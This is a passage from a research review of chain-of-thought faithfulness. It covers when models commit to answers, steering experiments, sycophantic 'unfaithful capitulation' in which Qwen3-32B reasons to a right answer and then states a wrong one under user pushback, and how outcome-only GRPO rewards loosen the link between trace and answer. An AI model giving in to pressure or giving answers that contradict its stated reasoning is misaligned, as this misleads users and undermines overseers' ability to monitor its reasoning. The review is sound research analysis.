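| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond may arise because most MMLU questions require recall, while GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions take several steps. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers from the start of the trace, but its predictions for the smallest distilled model began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

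The comparison slightly disadvantages the monitor, because it could give no answer while the probe always had to choose one. But this was true for both sets of questions, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the family a model belongs to mattered more than difficulty. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in whatever answer it gave. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

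i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Every trace has a largest rise, so every trace has a boundary under this definition, even if the transition is gradual. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests a sudden transition. The boundary often came after only 13% to 23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model, compared with 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

The disagreement about difficulty may come from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces on questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those questions are the most likely to produce performative text. They therefore measured how soon a model settles when it needs the trace. Even then, the model sometimes settled on a wrong guess first. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's traces were more than twice as long when they included a confident guess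 that the model later abandoned (688 tokens against 306).

They also tested whether the text after the boundary mattered by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 competition problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
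|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap between the columns partly reflects the design, because only the second condition left a clean derivation in the context for the model to use. The right-hand column is informative by itself because the model usually kept its answer despite wrong numbers in the later text, which is close to the contradiction that early commitment could cause. But some of the unchanged numbers may have stated the answer. The later text also still had some influence, since 28% of answers changed when half the numbers did.

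These measurements can't show how often early commitment causes natural contradictions. Scalena and colleagues compared each early answer with the one the model was forced to give after the full trace, but they compared neither answer with the conclusion written in the trace. If the model answered C, their result would be the same whether the trace had concluded B or C.

On short arithmetic problems, answers don't seem to settle early. *The Last Word Often Wins* stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each step of grade-school problems. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually after that. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes on multi-step arithmetic and also concluded that models compute their answers iteratively as they write out the reasoning, and that the reasoning is faithful. This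 may be because such solutions end soon after the calculation does, whereas a reasoning model can have the result and then spend hundreds of words checking it.

### Measuring commitment at every step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tracked when nine open-weight models committed to an answer in their traces on seven benchmarks. The researchers used a logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the trace up to that point.

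The two labels matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The match rate depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which involves finding routes through a graph.

The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0% of events, was what they call confabulated steps, in which the labels disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has committed to an answer.

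That interpretation probably overstates how often models keep writing steps after committing to an answer, because the definition doesn't require the model to have committed. The definition also covers steps where the correct answer has already appeared in the trace but its probability stays low. A trace on a multiple-choice question can mention the right option early by listing all of them. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the model had not committed to the answer two or more steps before the text gave it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figure was 99.4%, and the answer generally appeared in the text before its probability passed the threshold.

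The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect early commitment to a wrong one. Another of the five types, "contradictory states", covers confident disagreements between the two labels, despite its name, and not between a trace's conclusion and the final answer. These states made up 7.1% of mismatches in Qwen2.5-32B and 28.9% in the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but this doesn't mean distillation made answers contradict traces more often.

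Three interventions tested whether these readings had anything to do with the answer:

- Replacing the text of steps that showed only the confabulated pattern changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighboring or random steps did more damage.
- Cutting a trace at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This suggests that the model didn't need what followed, although the same result would appear if these steps tended to come late in the trace.
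- Removing the direction associated with the answer's token from the model's activations changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. This figure comes from 20 problems and the most effective of several strengths. The effect in that model peaked in late layers, where the intervention may simply stop the model from writing the answer, whenever it had settled on it.

The replacement test is the best evidence that some of the text is dispensable, but the ProsQA results show why a trace can still be necessary when the model commits early. The models solved almost none of these problems without a trace and more than 94% with one. R1-Qwen-32B was 98.3% accurate even though its two labels matched on only 32.9% of steps. If it settles on an answer well before stating it, it presumably still needs the first few steps to find that answer.

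### Predicting the answer before the trace begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict models' answers from their activations before the models had written any reasoning. They gave five ordinary language models yes-or-no questions on four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and task, they averaged the activations from just before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed along it.

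On three of the tasks, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 model-task combinations. On logical deduction, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also raised accuracy most on that task, so the models were probably working out more of the answer as they wrote.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found an early signal in reasoning models too, but its probes used the first few tokens of the trace to predict whether the answer would be right. A model could encode that information without having chosen an answer.

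Even when an answer can be predicted in advance, the model can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning about anachronisms with an ellipsis, the model changed only 6% of its answers, which suggests it rarely needed the reasoning. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the model changed 78%.

They then steered the models toward the wrong answer by adding the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations during generation. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the wrong answer, as when one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct and the answer contradicted it. A model that was told limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall repeated this and then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

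A judge model classified the steered responses, and Cox and colleagues checked its consistency on a random sample of 200. The judge originally classified 47 of these as having false premises that supported the answer, 40 as having true premises that didn't support it, and 108 as having false premises that didn't support it. It mistakenly labeled the remaining five as sound.

The conclusion did not follow in about three quarters of the sample, which seems to count against the idea that early commitment usually produces agreement. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly without affecting any earlier commitment. Strong steering also made some of the text incoherent.

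The effect hardly appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its answers were harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed very few of them. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use the trace for more of the computation that decides the answer, though this form of steering may just be a poor way to influence them.

### Right answers after invalid traces

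*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) could check every step of a trace automatically, unlike most of these studies, because it used computer-generated word problems in which the quantities and their dependencies are known. A typical problem gives the number of glands in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and the model must find the number of organs in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22.

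The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained from scratch. A checking program counted a trace as valid if it defined each quantity before using it, used the right inputs at each step, did the arithmetic correctly and ended with the quantity in the question. The main model was trained only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
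|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had a step that used the wrong input, and most of the others broke the expected format. The checker compares the names of quantities as well as their numbers, so it can reject an input that happens to have the right value. With only 23 possible answers, some answers will also be right by chance. An invalid trace may therefore agree with its answer, and may even contain most of the calculation that produced it.

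This pattern is consistent with the finding that traces are less performative on harder questions. On a hard problem, a model can depend more on its trace and also make more mistakes in it.

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of problems correctly within the range they had trained on. A model trained to answer without any trace scored 87.6%, so the unrelated traces evidently did not help. The models trained on unrelated traces succeeded mostly on short problems. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15, where always answering zero would score about 15%.

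These models had effectively learned to answer without using their traces. The traces worked through a different problem from the one being answered, so there was no reason to expect their results to match the final answers. Training can therefore make answers almost completely independent of traces, but it did so here only because the answers in the training data were also independent of the traces.

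Other models learned from traces in which the first part had the right tokens in random order. With 30% of the sentences jumbled, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without a trace. None of its traces passed the checker, but it clearly benefited from writing them. Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model may have done useful computation internally even when its trace is invalid. They also warn against extrapolating directly from such small models to the most capable ones.

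### Computed early or remembered

The same experiments distinguish early commitment from memory retrieval. The problem generator can produce more than 90 trillion kinds of solution, not counting changes to the numbers, so a model is very unlikely to have stored the answer to a test problem. When the model solves a short problem without a trace, it must be computing the answer from the question.

Probes and forced answers can't distinguish a computed answer from a remembered one, because either method would give the same early reading for both. Boppana and colleagues attribute the early answers on MMLU to recall, which is plausible for a question about a historical term, but their methods don't test it. The early lead of the planted answers that Wang and colleagues tracked did come from the weights, but the researchers knew this only because they had planted the answers there.

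Changing a number in the question, as MemoReason did with documents, would help separate computation from memory. An early reading that changed to match the new solution would point to computation, while one that stayed the same would point to memory.

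## Correct traces followed by wrong answers under user pressure

Language models often give up a right answer when a user objects to it, even if the user offers no evidence. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they usually measure it by whether the answer changes. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, also looked at the traces and found that in many cases the model reasoned its way back to the right answer and then gave a wrong one. They call this contradiction unfaithful capitulation.

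### Eight objections to a right answer

Each dialogue in the experiment has nine rounds, and the model answers a question in the first. In each of the other eight, the user objects and repeats the question, with the whole conversation so far in the context. The objections come in random order, and none includes any evidence. In two of them, the user names a wrong answer, for example by asking whether the answer should be B. In the other six, which include "Are you sure?", an insult, and a claim that most people disagree, the user doesn't name an answer.

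The main model is Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched off. It answered 700 four-option general-knowledge questions from MT-Consistency, 700 questions with up to ten options from MMLU-Pro, and 700 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as a judge to identify the option each trace settled on, or to report that there was none. They gave it only the trace, without the question or the correct answer.

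One example is a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The correct option is C, between two folds at the back of the mouth, and option D is "at all three sites". The model first answered C. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the new trace worked through the options and ended with "The answer is C", but the model then replied that the correct answer was D.

### How often the trace was still right

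The first flip is the first round in which the model gives a wrong answer to a question it initially answered correctly. The main measure is whether the trace in that round still reached the right answer.

| Questions | Thinking | Questions with a flip | First flips analyzed | Trace still right at first flip (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% (39–62) |
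| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% (9–19) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% (35–65) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% (9–24) |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 25 | 32.0% (17–52) |

With thinking on, about half of the first flips on the two multiple-choice sets were unfaithful capitulations. The rate was similar, 55.1%, when the researchers removed the options from MT-Consistency and asked for short answers, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing a letter.

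Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate on GSM8K to arithmetic, where the last reasoning step is the answer. That is plausible, but the 32.0% rate is only eight of 25 cases, and its interval overlaps those of the other datasets.

### The same results as shares of questions

The figures of about 50% and about 13% are shares of flips, and thinking also makes flips much rarer. The roughly fourfold difference therefore does not mean that thinking makes unfaithful capitulation four times as common across all questions. Multiplying each share by the corresponding flip rate gives the share of questions on which a first flip followed a correct trace. These products and the counts behind them were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.

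| Questions | Thinking | Flips after a right trace | Other flips | Flips after a right trace, share of questions | Other flips, share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 34 | 33 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 23 | 156 | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 20 | 20 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 12 | 70 | 5.4% | 31.7% |

Thinking mainly reduces the cases in which the reasoning and the answer both fail, which fell from about 26% to 6% of questions on MT-Consistency. Unfaithful capitulations became somewhat more common on both sets, but neither increase is clearly larger than sampling error. Their share of flips rose mostly because other flips became less common.

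The denominators may be incomplete. Dividing the number of flips by the flip rate should give the number of questions behind each rate. For MT-Consistency this gives about 558 with thinking and 595 without, which could be the questions that the model first answered correctly. For MMLU-Pro it gives only about 229 and 221 out of 700, which seems too low for this model's accuracy. Some runs may be missing, or the analysis may have dropped flips whose traces reached no conclusion, which would make the shares in the table too high. The counts avoid this problem and show the same pattern.

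Other research also suggests that reasoning protects right answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman's earlier *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that eight of nine reasoning models withstood nearly identical objections better than GPT-4o did. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning reduced sycophancy, especially when the model's original answer was correct. Objections can also help when the first answer was wrong. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when models have enough room to reason, they correct themselves more than they give in, but a measure that starts from right answers can't record those corrections.

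Li and colleagues describe the comparison between thinking on and off as causal evidence that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. The comparison does show that thinking changes how often the model flips, but it is less convincing evidence about the gap because the two sets of flips come from different questions. With thinking off there is also no separate trace, and the paper doesn't specify what the judge read instead. If the judge read visible working that already included the answer, the working and the answer would nearly always agree.

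The researchers also compared five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, the trace was right at a larger share of first flips with thinking on than with it off, by 14 to 67 percentage points. These runs used a fixed order of objections and a different judge, and the figures for Qwen3-32B were 69% with thinking on and 23% with it off, instead of 50.7% and 12.8%. The direction of the difference therefore seems more reliable than any particular rate.

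### How far to trust the labels

Because Qwen3-32B was judging its own traces, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to recheck 260 of them, including 100 from unfaithful capitulations. Of those 100, GPT-4o identified the same option as Qwen3-32B in 86, a different option in one, and no clear conclusion in 13. It found a clear conclusion in every rechecked case where the trace and answer were both right. Some of the apparent contradictions therefore follow traces without a clear conclusion. If the 86% agreement also holds for first flips, the 50.7% on MT-Consistency would fall to about 44%.

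The researchers cut each trace to 6,000 characters, roughly a thousand words, but didn't specify which part they kept. If they kept the beginning, the first judge could have missed a late change of conclusion. The second judge, GPT-4o, couldn't check for this error because it read the same shortened text.

The results from other models are much weaker. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes a separate trace, had a correct trace at 12 of 14 first flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B ran with its thinking mode off and instructions to reason in the reply, and its reasoning was correct at 4 of 21 and 2 of 9. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a separate reasoning channel. They acknowledge that these samples are small, and two models with about 30 flips each can't establish that conclusion.

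### What the model favored just after the trace

To find where the wrong letter came from, Li and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B right after its trace, added a short phrase introducing the answer, and read the probability of each possible letter.

| Trace | Final answer | Cases | Average probability of the right letter | Right letter most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 0.96 | 98.0% |
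| Right | Wrong | 80 | 0.82 | 83.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

In about 84% of unfaithful capitulations, the correct letter was still the most likely answer just after the trace. The paper mentions 12,600 responses in connection with this test, but the 84% comes from only 80 of them. Across four introductory phrases, the share ranged from 83.8% to 91.2%.

This is good evidence that the judge usually read the traces correctly, since the model would have given the right letter if it had answered immediately. It also makes shortened traces less of a concern, assuming the model had its full trace in this test.

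It is harder to explain why the model then gave a different letter. Li and colleagues propose that something overrides the right answer between these probabilities and the letter, possibly a competition in the late layers between the trace's conclusion and the user's suggestion. But the probabilities already include the work of every layer, and only the random draw of a letter comes after them. So if the test matched the original reply exactly, a wrong letter could only be an unlucky draw. Otherwise, something in the original context must have been different, and the obvious candidate is text that the model wrote before the letter.

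Chance could explain more of these cases than it seems to. A model that gives the right letter a 99% probability in each of eight rounds would still pick a wrong one at least once on 7.7% of questions (1 − 0.99⁸), which is close to the 6.1% on MT-Consistency. The researchers released the random seeds for their runs, which suggests that the model sampled its words instead of always choosing the most likely one.

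The last row of the table is difficult to explain by chance. In those 197 cases, the trace was wrong and the right letter had an average probability of 5%, yet the model answered correctly. More likely, the model reconsidered the question as it wrote the reply. The same process could turn a right conclusion into a wrong answer. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, explaining first similarly led R1-Qwen-7B away from the altered conclusions.

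Two details count against this account. In the tonsil reply, as printed, the letter comes almost immediately, with no explanation before it. Also, one of the four introductory phrases was the model's own, and after it the right letter was still the most likely in 86.2% of cases. If that phrase included everything the model had originally written before its letter, the intervening text can't be the cause, but the paper doesn't specify how much it included. Recording the probability of each option after every word of the original reply would show whether the intervening text is the cause.

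### Whether the user's suggestion is responsible

Li and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to late attention to the letter that the user named. They write that the harm concentrates in rounds six and seven, where the user suggests a wrong answer, but the objections came in random order, so those rounds had no fixed content. They probably mean the sixth and seventh objections on their list, which name wrong answers. They don't break down the results by objection or measure attention, so the claim remains untested.

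Other evidence suggests that the user doesn't need to name a letter. In the tonsil example, the user had only asked whether the model was sure. Unfaithful capitulations also appeared from the first objection onward, and no single round triggered them.

The earlier study provides only a rough check because it counts all flips, not just those that follow a correct trace. It attributes 128 flips by a Qwen3 model to particular objections. Nine followed a suggested wrong answer, and 30 followed a group of three objections, only one of which named an answer. At least 89 of the 128, or 70%, therefore followed an objection that named no answer. An answer named in an earlier round could still have influenced these flips, since it stayed in the context. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that suggesting a wrong answer had the highest or second-highest flip rate in every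 model.

A better test would replay the same conversation without the objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this about 760,000 times across eleven models, comparing each line of pushback with a matched control that omitted it. They found that the models most affected by users who asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones most affected by users who merely challenged them. Li and colleagues combine the two kinds of objection and never repeat the question without one, so some of the answer changes they observed might have happened without an objection.

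*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was associated with giving in to the user. Removing it lowered the flip rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), about 27% of the original rate. Removing the direction at the end of a correct trace would test the proposed explanation more directly than the letter probabilities can.

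### Rewriting the answer to match the trace

Li and colleagues tested whether making answers follow their traces would improve accuracy. Whenever the judge found a mismatch, the model wrote a new answer using the trace's conclusion as a guide. Final accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on MT-Consistency and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro, and hardly changed on GSM8K. On MT-Consistency, 13% of the rewrites corrected the answer and 56% harmed it. On MMLU-Pro, 19% corrected it and 35% harmed it.

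They attribute the failure to the content of the traces. Under pressure, a trace mentions both the right option and the user's, so a model instructed to follow the trace may choose either one.

A simpler explanation is that the judge doesn't know which answer is right, so the rewrite also happens when the trace is wrong and the answer is right. Making the answer follow the trace then makes a right answer wrong. If a harm means that a right answer became wrong, at least 56% of the mismatches on MT-Consistency involved a right answer, so those mismatches can't have been unfaithful capitulations. The letter-probability test fits this explanation too, since it included 197 right answers after wrong traces and only 80 wrong answers after right traces, although the paper doesn't explain how these cases were selected.

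The paper doesn't define harm precisely, and it may have compared each rewritten answer with one from a separate run. If the simpler reading is correct, answers that contradicted the trace in this experiment more often improved on it than departed from a correct one, and a mismatch alone is no reason to prefer the trace.

### Looking for the same pattern elsewhere

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment. In the closest independent test, *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models questions about images. They kept the questions each model first answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer, either with the question or in a second message.

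Models often accepted the user's wrong answer, but they usually did so in their traces as well as in their final answers. A sound trace preceded a wrong answer in at most 2.0% of any model's responses when the user's claim came with the question, and at most 1.0% when it came in a second message. These cases never made up more than about 9% of wrong answers (calculated here from the published percentages), compared with around half in Qwen3-32B. Every message in this study named a wrong answer, so this pattern should have been more common if attention to the user's suggestion were the main cause.

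The two studies measure slightly different things. Islam and colleagues counted a trace as sound only if it showed no sign of giving in, so a trace that wavered before reaching the right answer might not qualify. Their judges also saw the trace, the final answer and the correct answer together, and a wrong final answer may have made them more critical of the trace. Islam and colleagues gave models one message, whereas Li and colleagues gave them eight, although they saw the effect from the first objection.

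*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) also found the model giving in within the trace. It identified the sentences in R1-Llama-8B's traces that most affected whether the model gave in. Of these, 41% gave plausible but false reasons for the user's answer, and 22% treated the user's suggestion as a constraint. The method examines only sentences in the trace, so it couldn't find cases where the model gave in after the trace.

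In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five ways of asserting the wrong answer, and replaced the trace with the correct one the same model had written before the user said anything. They kept the user's message in the prompt and had the model write only a final answer.

| Questions | Wrong answers tested | Right answer restored |
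|---|---|---|
| MathVision (competition mathematics with figures) | 144 | 79.2% |
| PathVQA (yes-or-no questions about pathology images) | 102 | 31.4% |

More than two thirds of the answers to the pathology questions stayed wrong even though they came right after the model's own correct reasoning, compared with only about a fifth on the mathematics problems. This fits the suggestion by Li and colleagues that an answer is harder to separate from a trace that calculates it. On mathematics, GPT-5.4-Mini recovered half of its answers, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered about 95%. These were the questions on which the models gave in to user pressure most easily, so the results don't show how often correct reasoning is followed by a wrong answer in ordinary use.

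### Why no competing memory is needed

Wang and colleagues had to change a model's weights to create a memory that opposed its trace. In these experiments the weights stay the same, so a new memory can't explain why the model switches to a wrong answer. The model answers correctly at first, so its existing memories of the question weren't enough to cause the error, and only the conversation has changed since then.

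In the experiment with restored traces, the trace is correct and the model answered correctly when it first wrote it, but many answers are wrong when the prompt includes the user's message. In p(y | x, z), the trace z is the same, but x has changed because it includes the conversation. A user's message can therefore make another answer more likely, as the stored association does in the competition hypothesis.

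Memory may still affect which wrong answer the model gives. "At all three sites" could have been its second choice from the start, perhaps because such options are often correct in exams, and the user's doubt might have been enough to make the model switch to it. Li and colleagues don't report the probability the model assigned to each option before the first objection.

Recency is another possible explanation that doesn't involve memory. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) suggests that answers can contradict their traces partly because recent text has too much influence. Recency might explain the influence of words in the reply itself, but it can't explain why a user's message would outweigh the trace, since the message comes before the trace.

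Models can also give wrong answers after correct reasoning when no user objects. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* gave five models logic problems in which familiar operations had unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on problems seven steps deep, and its written reasoning was correct in all 31 cases. The unfamiliar names make it unlikely that the model was recalling a stored answer.

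## How training ties the answer to the trace or loosens it

Training also affects how closely a model's answer follows its trace. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward usually scores the final answer and ignores the content of the trace. Several groups have found that this outcome-only reward makes contradictions more common. Wang and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its reasoning, which seems to conflict with those findings.

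### One score for the whole response

All of these groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question. The model writes a group of G responses, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward r. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a response with no recognizable answer earns −0.5. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

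Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO keeps each change small by limiting how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update and by penalizing the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose B is the right answer to a physics question, and the model answers it eight times.

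| Number of responses | Trace concludes | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | D | B | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Nothing | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | D | D | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | B | C | −1 | −1 |

With four rewards of 1 and four of −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Every right answer therefore gets an advantage of 1, including the one that contradicts its trace. In the last row, the trace derives B correctly, but the wrong answer's advantage of −1 also applies to the trace, so training makes that sound derivation less likely.

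Wang and colleagues add that answers retrieved from memory dilute the reward for real reasoning. If the two unsupported answers in the example had been wrong, only two of the eight responses would have been right, and each would have had an advantage of 1.73 instead of 1. They describe this dilution as unfairly penalizing genuine reasoning, which is a little strong, since the advantage of the reasoned answers shrinks but stays positive.

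An outcome-only reward can also tie the answer to the trace. When the trace reaches the right answer, the model gets more reward for giving that answer than for giving another, so it learns to follow its trace. When the trace reaches a wrong answer, the same reward teaches the model to depart from it. The balance should depend on which is right more often, the trace's conclusion or the answer the model would otherwise give. If traces are right 90% of the time and direct answers 50%, the model gets more reward by following the trace, whereas at 55% and 70% it gets more by ignoring it. Following the trace probably works better for long arithmetic. Ignoring it may work better for some questions about pictures, because a model can recognize an object more reliably than it can describe how it did so. None of these studies tests this account directly, but it helps explain some of their results.

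### Rising inconsistency in models that reason about images

The clearest record of inconsistency during training comes from Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, on image-based questions with an outcome-only reward. They tested it at intervals on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks, using a judge model to extract each trace's conclusion and compare it with the final answer.

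The share of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6% over training, but the share of answers that were both right and consistent started at 47.3%, reached 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, and ended at 47.4%. In one example, the model works out that X = −11 in its trace but gives 10 as its final answer, which the reward program accepts.

However, the published rates imply that most of the inconsistent responses at the end of training, about 326 of 481, had a wrong final answer. So the model had not simply learned to give right answers despite faulty traces. On multiple-choice questions, the model often reasoned its way to one option and then gave the letter of another. On open-ended questions, it often derived one result and then gave a different number without deriving it.

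The judge read only text, so it sometimes flagged an answer letter as inconsistent when the options appeared only in the image. It could make this error before training too, so the error probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The size of the rise is less certain. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues report that the share of inconsistent responses rose from 5.04% to 8.24% after training on the same image data, and they don't explain why this is less than half of the main figure.

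Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a smaller change in a version of the same model that had already learned from written traces. After GRPO, the share of responses that a judge considered consistent fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, which contains questions about videos. Human experts who read 50 responses from each set also found less consistency after GRPO, but the differences were three responses on one set and two on the other.

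In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of GRPO training in four Qwen models and used GPT-5 to label them for consistency. Inconsistency between trace and answer persisted throughout training and often grew. It was lower on questions about what an image shows than on mathematics and visual puzzles. They count a trace with no clear conclusion as inconsistent, whereas Jia and colleagues leave out responses without a valid answer, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. *CORA*'s broad definition probably explains why the smallest model was inconsistent on 100% of one puzzle benchmark while answering 51.1% of it correctly.

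Two of these studies differ on which side of a contradiction is usually right. Cao and colleagues found that in inconsistent responses the final answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion, as we'd expect if the reward had trained the models to override bad traces. For Video-R1-7B, another GRPO-trained model, Huang and colleagues found right reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses on MMVU and the reverse in only 2.5%. If those labels refer to the trace's conclusion, following every trace would have raised the model's accuracy from 62.9% to about 79%, and an outcome-only reward should have strongly encouraged the model to do so. More likely, some of the "right" traces contained sensible reasoning but didn't quite reach the right option.

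### Rewarding agreement between trace and answer

Each group then added a second reward meant to favor answers that the trace supports. The groups differ mainly in how they check for that support.

**Shuffled options.** Huang and colleagues shuffle the answer options, give the model its finished trace again, and ask for a second answer. On top of the usual reward, a response earns 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if only one is, 0.3 if both are wrong but agree, and 0 otherwise. A sound trace followed by a wrong first answer can still earn 0.9, which partly fixes the problem in the last row of the example above. The penalty for disagreement is mild, since a right first answer loses only 0.1 if the second is wrong.

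**A trained classifier.** Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a small text classifier on about 90,000 of the labeled responses, divided between training and testing. It estimates the probability that a trace supports its answer, and was right on 87.3% of the test examples (81.0% in mathematics, 97.3% in puzzles). They normalize this reward separately from the reward for correctness and then add the two advantages:

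A = α × (r_task − mean_task) / std_task + β × (r_cons − mean_cons) / std_cons

Normalizing the two rewards separately keeps small differences in consistency from producing large advantages when all eight answers are right. If four responses have consistency scores of 0.9 and the other four have 0.8, adding the rewards before normalizing would give advantages of 1 and −1, as far apart as those for right and wrong answers in the earlier example. Normalizing separately, with β set to 0.05 as it was for spatial questions, gives only 0.05 and −0.05. When Cao and colleagues added the rewards first, inconsistency on MathVista fell to 0.5%, but accuracy was lower on all five benchmarks than with separate normalization.

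Lin and colleagues trained models to answer text-only questions on law and medicine, and used a small (7-billion-parameter) Qwen model to list the options identified as correct in each trace. They penalized a response if the list didn't match the final answer or if the trace contained no clear verdicts. In a short first stage, they rewarded the model being trained for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer was right. Without this stage, responses became much shorter and more superficial, apparently because a trace with little reasoning contains little to penalize.

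Jia and colleagues have a judge model rank only the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge puts one first, two tied in the middle and one last. The ranking adds 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 to their reward of 1, while incorrect responses earn 0. The advantages are then about 1.79, 0.89, 0.89 and 0 for the correct responses, and −0.89 for each incorrect one. The correct response with the weakest reasoning has an advantage of 0, so training no longer encourages it.

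The table compares each method with GRPO alone. The averages were calculated for this report from the published values. The inconsistency rates can't be compared between rows.

| Study | Tests averaged | Inconsistent, GRPO alone | Inconsistent, second reward added | Accuracy, GRPO alone | Accuracy, second reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MathVista and MMVU | 19.5% | 14.9% | 65.6% | 68.6% |
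| Cao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Five image benchmarks | 12.5% | 5.6% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Law and medicine | 24.7% | 8.2% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
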